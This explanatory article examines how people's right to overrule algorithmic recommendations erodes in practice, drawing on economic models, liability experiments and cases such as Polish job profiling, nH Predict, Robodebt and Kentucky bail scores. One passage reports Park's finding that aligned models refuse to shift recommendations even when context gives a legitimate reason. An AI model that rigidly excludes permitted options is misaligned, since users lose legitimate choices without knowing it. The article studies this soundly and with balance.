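Pilots follow a collision advisory because the rules require it, but the lender's clerk accepted 980 in every 1,000 credit recommendations despite being free to reject any of them. An economic model from 1997 explains how a right to decide can lose most of its practical effect even when no one has limited it, without assuming that anyone is lazy or gullible.

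### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who have to choose a project. At first, neither knows how any project would turn out, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each can make an effort to find out. Their interests overlap enough that the boss would rather have the subordinate's favourite project than none.

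The boss has formal authority and can always overrule the subordinate. A boss who has studied the projects will do so whenever the subordinate proposes the wrong one. Without having studied them, the boss could only replace the proposal with a blind guess or with nothing, so it makes sense to approve it, which gives the subordinate real authority.

Suppose the subordinate finds the answer 80 percent of the time and the boss 25 percent. The boss's own choice prevails in 25 percent of cases, and the subordinate's in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 percent. In the other 15 percent, neither knows enough to act. If new duties cut the boss's success rate to 5 percent, the subordinate's share rises to 76 percent, even though the boss's powers have not changed.

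A boss puts less effort into checking a subordinate who usually finds a good project and wants much the same things as the boss, because checking then brings little benefit.

### What a better AI does to human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to this model. A firm gives the final say to either an employee or the AI. The model uses these symbols:

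- *E* is the probability that the AI finds the answer, meaning that it learns what every project would bring. Otherwise it recommends nothing.
- *e* is the probability that the employee finds the answer, which also measures the employee's effort. The effort costs the employee *g(e)*.
- *B* is the firm's gain from the project that suits it best, and *αB* is its gain from the employee's favourite.
- *b* is the employee's benefit from their own favourite, and *βb* is their benefit from the firm's favourite, which is the one the AI recommends.

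Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean that the two sides' interests are closer.

An employee with the final say picks their own favourite if they have found the answer, and otherwise accepts whatever the AI recommends. Their expected benefit, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

The employee keeps working until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings. This happens when (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e), where g′(e) is the cost of slightly more effort. With the simple cost function g(e) = e²/2 and with b set to 1, the result is

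e = 1 − Eβ.

The AI's choice takes effect when the AI has found the answer and the employee has not, which happens with probability (1 − e)E = βE². Athey and colleagues do not state this probability, but it follows from their equations. For β = 0.9, the outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | E = 0.5 | E = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The employee finds the answer and decides | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| The AI's choice takes effect | 0.225 | 0.729 |
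| Neither finds the answer | 0.225 | 0.081 |

The AI's share more than triples, although no one's formal rights change. If the employee had kept working as hard as before, the better AI would have raised its share only to 0.405, so most of the increase comes from the employee's reduced effort. The formal right still has some effect, because giving the AI the final say at E = 0.9 would lower the employee's effort further, from 0.19 to 0.10.

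The model assumes that the employee knows exactly how reliable the AI is. In the basic version, the AI also never recommends the wrong project, because it stays silent when it has no answer. A real clerk often can't tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. The model also covers only a single decision and leaves out habit, fatigue, automation bias, bonuses for good results and fear of blame. Its numbers show whether effort rises or falls, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular employee will check.

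A firm could pay people to check more carefully, but Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* cites research by Gérard Cachon showing that the cost of motivating inspection rises as AI improves. If a check costs $2 of an employee's time and the AI is wrong in one case in 20, the firm pays $40 for each error it catches. If the AI is wrong in one case in 200, the firm pays $400.

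### Why a firm might prefer a less reliable AI

When the employee has the final say, the firm's expected gain is eαB + (1 − e)EB. If α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and B = 1, the firm gains 0.80 without an AI. With an AI that finds the answer 40 percent of the time (E = 0.4), it gains only 0.656, because the employee makes less effort and the AI often finds no answer. The gain returns to 0.80 at E = 0.8 and rises to 0.881 at E = 0.9. With this cost function, an AI is worth having only if E is at least α.

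This result assumes that the employee always finds the answer when working without an AI. If the work were twice as hard, so that the employee alone found the answer only half the time, an AI with E = 0.4 would raise the firm's gain from 0.40 to about 0.53. A mediocre AI is therefore most likely to do harm when it leads capable, motivated people to put in less effort, and it may help people who were already struggling.

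Athey and colleagues show that if employees make much less effort when the AI is better, a firm may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best available. It may also prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes. For example, drivers might plan their own routes more carefully if the software's routes always took them through the worst traffic. A hospital would find such a policy hard to defend after an accident, and the policy is pointless if the AI is almost perfect, because employees would have few errors to find.

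For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. According to Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the weaker AI also spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

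### Defaults and the duty to explain

Even someone willing to make an effort may decide differently once a recommendation becomes the default. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail already saw a score for each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, in *Algorithmic Help*). They could still decide either way.

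*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of an algorithm's recommendation from the effect of its prediction. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. A judge who could already see the predicted score learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, but had an official suggestion to follow or depart from.

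*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, found that in the management cases the AI's output became the "default directive" around which people organised their work. One worker in the study compared the system to "a new manager". Clinicians, by contrast, kept the final decision and used the system as an assistant.

People are more likely to accept a default when they must explain rejecting it but not accepting it. In the clinic where the ordering software selects a recommended tablet by default, a doctor who wants a different one needs three minutes to type a reason. The doctor will do this to prevent a dangerous drug interaction, but may not bother if the alternative is only slightly better.

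Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate can start a project without approval and the boss can stop it later, though stopping it does some harm. The boss then intervenes only when the project would do more harm than stopping it would. This can be a sensible way to avoid trivial interference, but in the clinic, small errors that nobody thinks worth three minutes can add up over thousands of prescriptions. The software's log will also contain only the objections that doctors typed, so managers may conclude that doctors had no others.

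### Workload and targets

A reviewer with 160 cases in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can check only 40 cases and must decide the other 120 based on little more than the recommendation, though all 160 may still count as human decisions under the written procedure.

Aghion and Tirole give overload and urgency as two reasons why real authority moves to subordinates. In their account of urgency, a boss deciding whether to launch a product can keep investigating, but every day of delay leaves less time before the product becomes obsolete. The shorter that time is, the sooner the boss stops checking. A boss who trusts the subordinate enough will approve the proposal without checking it.

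They also argue that some overload can be good for an organisation. A boss with too many subordinates can't interfere with all of them, which encourages each one to show initiative because their proposals will probably go through. This benefit largely disappears when the subordinate is software. A credit model doesn't work harder when its reviewers are busy, so the lender saves on wages but loses control without getting extra initiative.

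Targets can have the same effect on people who do have time. If a manager counts completed cases, a reviewer who looks closely at any of them will complete fewer. Some insurers have set targets for how often reviewers agree with the system, and rejecting a recommendation makes such a target harder to meet even when the reviewer has good reason to reject it.

### How doubt disappears as a result is passed on

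In the 1950s, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described what they called "uncertainty absorption". People work out what the evidence means and then pass on only their conclusions (March and Simon, quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). The person who receives a conclusion can check whether it is consistent with other information, but mostly has to trust whoever produced it.

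People may stop rejecting recommendations when software hides the uncertainty behind them. For example, a model estimates from patchy records that a loan applicant has a 52 percent chance of missing payments. The lender's software labels every estimate above 50 percent "high risk", so the clerk's screen shows "refuse", just as it would for an applicant with a 95 percent chance. The clerk might have questioned the 52 percent estimate, but has no way of knowing that the case was close.

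March and Simon's process is useful because an organisation in which everybody re-examined all the evidence would get little done. Hansen and Borch argue that machine learning complicates it. From 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management, they found that firms use models to reduce uncertainty about markets but then face uncertainty about the models. Even the developers of a complex neural network may be unable to explain a particular prediction, so going back to the person who prepared the result may not recover the reasoning behind it.

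*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes human approval as substantive only if the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the person may take the blame for a result they could not control. The clerk who sees only "refuse" can override the recommendation but cannot inspect the evidence and objections.

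### Who chooses the options?

A manager can have plenty of time and evidence and still have little influence over the result. Suppose recruitment software reduces 300 applications to a shortlist of five. The manager interviews all five carefully and rejects the software's first choice, but the software had already eliminated 295 applicants, perhaps including somebody the manager would have preferred to everyone on the list.

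Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that sets the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the formal right to sign off. Park is mainly concerned with the company that supplies the AI, which trains the model towards values such as honesty and harm avoidance (called alignment). Its customers can change their instructions to the model but usually cannot undo that training.

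Park calls the range of recommendations that a customer can actually obtain the "behavioural feasible set". Suppose a model chooses between two options and, under neutral wording, recommends its preferred one with probability p. The minimum shift needed to bring the two options level is

−½ ln(4p(1 − p)),

using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The shift is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. If the supplier's training allows a shift of only 1, the customer may be able to reverse the first preference by describing the circumstances differently, but cannot reverse the second.

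Park tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Park could compare Meta's model before and after alignment, and found that alignment made the model much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were at least about as rigid. In a second test, alignment changed how the model ranked the interests of different groups affected by a decision.

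Some of this rigidity is desirable. A factory manager should not be able to get a model to recommend skipping a safety test. But as Park acknowledges, a limit that prevents harmful recommendations can also exclude legitimate ones. A manager who sees only the final recommendation may not realise that the supplier had already ruled out an alternative.

### Loss of skill

People who accept most recommendations get less practice at making the decision themselves. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. Those with the better AI did not improve over time, according to Big Think. This shows that they failed to gain skill over 44 résumés, which is weaker evidence that experienced people lose skill over years.

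If people do lose the skill of finding the answer themselves, they rely on the AI more and practice even less. In the model of Athey and colleagues, an employee working with an AI that finds the answer 90 percent of the time puts in an effort of 0.19. Suppose lack of practice makes finding the answer twice as hard. Effort falls to 0.095, and the AI's share of decisions rises from 0.729 to about 0.81, although the AI has not improved. A radiologist who rarely reads scans unaided could eventually find that checking the software takes too long to be worthwhile.

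### The risk of being wrong alone

People can point to the system if they follow a wrong recommendation, but they have to explain themselves if they reject a correct one. Albright's results are consistent with this, because a recommendation can reduce a judge's liability for a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants before trial hardly changed, so the extra deference seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

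Doctors face a similar choice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults act as potential jurors. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

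*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. It included German physicians because courts there rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
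|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose less reasonable than one who accepted it, though the gap among US adults was much smaller in 2023 than in 2020. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, a doctor who rejected the advice gave ordinary care, which lawyers had expected to be the safer choice, but doing so gave the doctor no extra protection. In the 2020 experiment, that doctor was rated slightly lower than one who accepted the advice, and in the later groups the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

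These experiments did not include cases without AI, but one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people judged cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

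Given these figures, a radiologist who is unsure whether to overrule an alarm has a clear reason to accept it. Accepting a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan, but rejecting a true one could lead to a lawsuit that is harder to defend than if the hospital had never bought the software. Information about the AI's mistakes reduces this pressure. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, only a third of participants sided with the patient after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

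Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up experiment in which 75 percent of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who read the scan once, but only 53 percent did so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

Mock jurors read a short description alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. So the percentages are poor estimates of how often doctors would lose. But believing that disagreement is risky is enough to make a doctor more reluctant to disagree.

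### When deference is the right response

People may stop rejecting recommendations because they have learned that the system is better than they are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. It found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Those judges would probably have made better decisions by deferring more, but a rule against all overrides would have wasted what the other 10 percent knew.

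In the model of Athey and colleagues, people may also defer for a good reason. It makes sense for an employee to stop searching for an answer that the AI will probably find. With β = 0.9, the employee's expected benefit rises from 0.60 to 0.83 as the AI's chance of finding the answer rises from 50 to 90 percent. At 90 percent, the firm gains too, as long as α is below 0.9.

But an AI that benefits the employee can hurt the firm. With the weak AI that finds the answer 40 percent of the time, the employee is slightly better off than without it because they can work less, while the firm's gain falls from 0.80 to 0.656. The model leaves out patients and loan applicants, who could lose even when both the employee and the firm gain.

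Clerks who defer because the system has been accurate have a reason to start checking again if somebody tells them its accuracy has fallen. But a three-minute deadline, an awkward form or the fear of blame gives clerks the same reason to agree whether the system is good or bad. An organisation could compare the two explanations by checking whether its staff reject more recommendations in the kinds of case where the system is known to do badly.

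People do not always defer to recommendations they may reject. Schwarting and Ulbricht (2022) argue in *Why Organization Matters in “Algorithmic Discrimination”* that US judges often play down the COMPAS risk scores that featured in the Loomis case, because the scores are ambiguous and partly repeat what judges already know, and because judges have a strong tradition of professional independence. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that executives may endorse AI evidence selectively, when it supports a decision they already prefer, in which case the AI gets credit for a choice it did not influence.

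Athey and colleagues fix the AI's reliability in advance, whereas a sensible organisation would adjust its deference as evidence came in. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models this by combining the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process:

action = w × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − w) × (reference recommendation).

The weight w given to the AI's recommendation runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on the AI's tested record and the risks involved, not on how confident the AI claims to be. For example, if w is 0.25 and the AI suggests investing 60 percent of a fund in shares while the reference process suggests 40 percent, the fund invests 45 percent. In Dixon's simulations, this adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good, while a simpler rule that quickly returned to the reference recommendation did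 best when the AI was persistently poor. Both need a reference recommendation that does not come from the AI, and an organisation may no longer be able to produce one if its staff have stopped making their own assessments.

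## What do the records of organisations show?

Clerks in Polish job centres were allowed to change the category a computer gave each unemployed person, but they accepted it in 99.4 percent of cases. Judges in Kentucky rejected most recommendations to release defendants before trial, which they also had the right to do. The table compares these two systems with three others.

| System | Official status | How often people departed from it | What departing took | What happened |
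|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | Advice to a clerk | 0.6 percent of cases | A change that the system recorded | The government dropped it in 2019 |
| nH Predict, UnitedHealth | A guide to planning care | No public figure | Missing a target and, reportedly, risking dismissal | A lawsuit is under way |
| Robodebt, Australia | An estimate that the recipient could dispute | No comparable figure, because recipients had to dispute it | Payslips and bank statements up to five years old | The government stopped relying on it in November 2019 |
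| Bail recommendations, Kentucky | Advice to a judge | About two-thirds of recommendations to release | Almost nothing | Most of the early gain in releases disappeared |
| Child-welfare scores, Allegheny County | Advice, with a "mandatory" flag on the highest scores | 34 percent of flagged cases | A supervisor's approval | Staff rejected wrong flags more often |

The Polish system added up points, and the Australian one averaged a person's income over a year. Neither needed advanced technology, yet both were harder to overrule than the statistical models in Kentucky and Allegheny County.

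### A category that clerks rarely changed

Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A clerk interviewed each person and filled in a form on screen, and the software turned the answers to 24 questions into a score. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was harder to employ. Every woman received one point for being a woman. A total of up to 22 points put someone in profile I, 23 to 59 in profile II, and 60 or more in profile III.

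A single answer could change a person's profile. Someone with 55 points from the other questions stayed in profile II if they said they could find work with some support, which added no points. If they said the job centre should find them work, they got 7 more points and moved to profile III.

People in profile II could apply for training, apprenticeships and help with starting a business. People in profile III lost access to nearly all of this, and job centres seldom ran the special programmes meant for them. They kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that profile III covered 33 percent of Poland's unemployed.

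Officially, the score was only advice and the clerk made the final decision. The 99.4 percent figure comes from a 2015 report published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The report drew on statistics from 100 job centres and on interviews. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues' *Time to Question if We Should* cites later Polish research that found clerks accepting profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. It also notes that the system recorded every change a clerk made, and describes this as a way of monitoring staff.

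A clerk who knowingly accepts a wrong profile isn't showing automation bias, because the software hasn't misled the clerk. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It found that policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology all affected how well clerks could supervise the software.

The acceptance rate may also understate clerks' influence. Niklas found that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to suit what the client expected. A clerk could do that by choosing different answers on the form, and the statistics would then show the profile as accepted.

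The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until Panoptykon won a court case over them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office called the exclusion of people in profile III "discriminating", and the government withdrew the system in 2019.

### Targets for nursing-home stays

In the United States, many older people get their public health cover through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans can pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how long each patient would need to stay.

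In a 2023 investigation of the system, Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. Two days before the insurer refused further payment, a NaviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's forecast of 16.6 days when arguing that Walter no longer qualified.

In the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT reports that employees had to keep almost exactly to the algorithm's forecasts or face dismissal, though UnitedHealth and NaviHealth told its reporters that the algorithm was only a guide. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the forecast number of days, and later within 1 percent. When employees argued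 that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with an average forecast of 17 days, or 850 days in all. If the target applies to the total, 3 percent allows 25.5 extra days and 1 percent allows 8.5. At 1 percent, a single patient who needs nine more days would use up the allowance, and the case manager could approve another extension only if someone else left earlier than forecast. Even if the forecasts were right on average, many patients could still need an extra week.

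A target like this also makes the algorithm look accurate. If a patient goes home on day 17 because the insurer has stopped paying, the forecast of 17 days looks correct in the records. Comparing forecasts with actual stays would therefore reveal very little about how long patients needed to stay.

These findings come from journalists, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action alleging that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that UnitedHealth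 broke this promise, which depends largely on whether the clinicians who signed the denials actually made the decisions. They do not have to show that using an algorithm is unlawful in itself.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2025 a judge allowed some of the claims to proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then postponed the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

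In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The defence relies on a doctrine under which courts cannot award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The families argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that the company has no good excuse for the delay. The court had not yet decided whether UnitedHealth wrongly denied anyone care.

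### A debt that stood unless the citizen disproved it

In Australia, the public rather than the staff had to override the computer. The government's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and tried to recover welfare overpayments from the 2010–11 financial year onwards. A person's benefit entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. But as the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains, the scheme averaged many people's income over the year, compared the average with what they had reported while on benefits, and treated the difference as the basis for a debt.

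Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. The student truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and to have declared none of it. The student seems to owe money to the government, although every payment was correct.

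The recipient then had to prove the estimate wrong, often by finding old payslips and bank statements. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand those documents itself. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of expecting people to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, when nobody had warned them to keep records.

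Even a count of successful disputes would be a poor measure of how accurate the debts were. Someone who had kept every payslip could disprove a false debt, but someone without that evidence might have to pay if their former employer had closed. Others would have assumed that the government's figures were right and not disputed them.

The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Royal Commission, which Catherine Holmes led from August 2022, concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. By then the government had agreed to refund the money and had settled a class action.

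An output that takes effect without anyone's approval needs thorough testing first, like the testing done on the pilots' collision advisories. Checking a few hundred Robodebt estimates against real payslips would have exposed the problem with averaging.

### Judges who rejected most recommendations

Kentucky's judges faced much less pressure to agree. Under a 2011 law, they received recommendations to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring a cash payment. The law professor Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that if judges had followed the recommendations, they would have released about 90 percent of defendants on those terms at the first bail decision. They released 29 percent, so they rejected at least two-thirds of the recommendations to release.

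According to The Intercept (2020), nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them. Albright found that the recommendations made some decisions more lenient, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared.

Unlike the Polish clerks who knowingly accepted wrong profiles, the judges did override their tools, but not evenly across defendants. Research from 2019, cited by The Intercept, found that judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied also did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Letting people override a tool is useful only if they know something the tool does not, or have a good reason to weigh the risks differently.

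A judge can also believe a risk score and still reject the recommendation that comes with it. The American Constitution Society (2018) explains that governments pair risk levels with recommended actions, often to reduce the number of people in jail. Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 15 percent chance of missing a court date, and the policy is to release anyone below 20 percent. A judge who would release only people below 10 percent will override the recommendation without doubting the forecast. Whether that override is a mistake depends on how much risk the public should accept to keep people out of jail, which the tool's accuracy doesn't determine.

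### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool in August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. It used public records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. If the tool gave any child in a report at least 18 for the risk of removal from home, the worker saw a "mandatory" flag and could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

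A software fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incorrect information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

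The tool influenced the workers. Among reports that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool arrived to 71 percent afterwards. But they still chose not to investigate 34 percent of the reports that appeared with the flag, and 43 percent of those flagged in error, even though overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval.

Workers were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services but only 15 percent of the others in that range. This is good evidence that the workers had recognised real risks, although the decision to offer services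 is also a human judgment.

The results do not show that workers knew the scores were wrong. The recalculated score is itself only a prediction, and a worker may simply have heard something alarming on the phone. Workers also followed more than half of the wrong flags. Still, a worker who relied only on the screen would have treated right and wrong scores alike.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still look at the original records, which contained the correct information even when the tool had miscalculated its inputs. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score may do worse, but the study can't show whether they would.

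Whether a system was officially mandatory or advisory was a poor guide to how people used it. Allegheny's workers rejected about a third of the flags labelled "mandatory", and Polish clerks rejected almost none of the profiles that were supposed to be advisory.

### Two offices with the same override rate

An override rate shows how often people reject a tool's answers, but not how often they are right to do so. Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Two offices use it on identical sets of cases, and each overrides 20 answers.

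| | Tool alone | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers overridden | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Errors at the end | 50 | 34 | 68 |

The last row follows from a simple formula:

errors at the end = the tool's errors − errors caught + right answers spoiled.

Both offices override 2 percent of the AI's answers, but Office A makes half as many errors as Office B. Office B would have made fewer errors if it had accepted every answer.

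Office B's staff could get this result without being especially careless or stubborn. The tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases, so reversing 20 answers at random would, on average, correct one error and spoil 19 right answers. The staff may be working hard on those files and still not know which answers are wrong. With yes/no answers, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

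A very low override rate limits how many errors people can have corrected by overriding, since each override corrects at most one. At the Polish rate, clerks changed six profiles in every 1,000. If 50 of those 1,000 had been wrong, at least 44 would have stayed wrong, unless clerks had fixed some by changing the answers on the form instead. A rate of 0.6 percent could still be reasonable if the tool was almost always right. A high rate like Kentucky's puts hardly any limit on how much good or harm overriding can do.

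Comparing override rates for right and wrong answers is more informative. Office A overrides 18 of the tool's 50 errors (36 percent) but only 2 of its 950 right answers (0.2 percent). Office B overrides 2 percent of each. Like Office A, Allegheny overrode wrong flags more often than flags overall (43 percent against 34 percent), but the gap is far smaller than Office A's.

Even a full count of errors gives each one the same weight. Investigating an innocent family would count the same as leaving a child in danger, and keeping a patient in a nursing home two days longer than necessary would count the same as sending another home unable to walk.

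### What data would tell them apart?

A manager could tell Office A from Office B by having a reviewer recheck the 20 overrides in each. The reviewer should not know which answer came from the tool and which from the staff, and must have a way to find out which was right. The reviewer would find 18 good overrides in one office and one in the other.

Rechecking only the overrides would miss most of the errors. Staff had accepted the tool's answer in 32 of Office A's 34 errors and 49 of Office B's 68, so the manager also needs a random sample of accepted files. A sample of 100 would turn up about three errors in Office A and five in Office B, which is too few to rank the offices reliably but enough to show that both are missing some.

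In many fields, nobody learns the right answer for every case. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether that person would have come to court. Researchers can sometimes estimate this by comparing judges who handle similar cases but release different shares of defendants. A panel of experts can review the files instead, as physicians have done with Utah's AI prescriptions, but that measures only whether the experts agree.

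For nH Predict, the insurer would need data on what happened to patients after they left. If those who went home on the forecast date returned to hospital more often than similar patients who stayed longer, the predicted stays were probably too short. The insurer would also need estimates that its case managers and physicians made before they saw the forecast, like the provisional decisions of the lender's clerks.

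Poland would have needed a different kind of test. Its job centres gave people in profile III very little help, so many of them would probably have stayed unemployed even if the software had misjudged them, which would have seemed to confirm the score. The job centres could have offered training to a random selection of people in profile III and compared how many of them found work with how many did so without an offer. This would have shown whether the software was excluding people whom training could have helped.

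## What do experiments show about how people check AI outputs?

Researchers who study job centres and courts seldom know which recommendations were wrong, but in an experiment they can plant errors and count how many people catch them.

Experiments on how people check AI outputs usually test for automation bias, which means checking a machine's recommendations too little. This can lead to errors of commission or omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of a harmless scar because the software marked it as a tumour. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour on a scan that the software marked as clear.

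*Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Pilots shut down the engine although the other instruments showed it running normally. In a simpler flight task, students without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of important events, while students with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to monitor will look less often at whatever the machine already seems to be monitoring.

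### A tool, a colleague and "ALEX-3"

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers check a document differently depending on who they think wrote it. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 percent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its org or workflow charts. About a week later, they invited the managers to review five documents containing planted errors, and 813 managers took part and passed an attention check. The detailed results come from a March 2026 draft, and the July 2026 version kept the main figures, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

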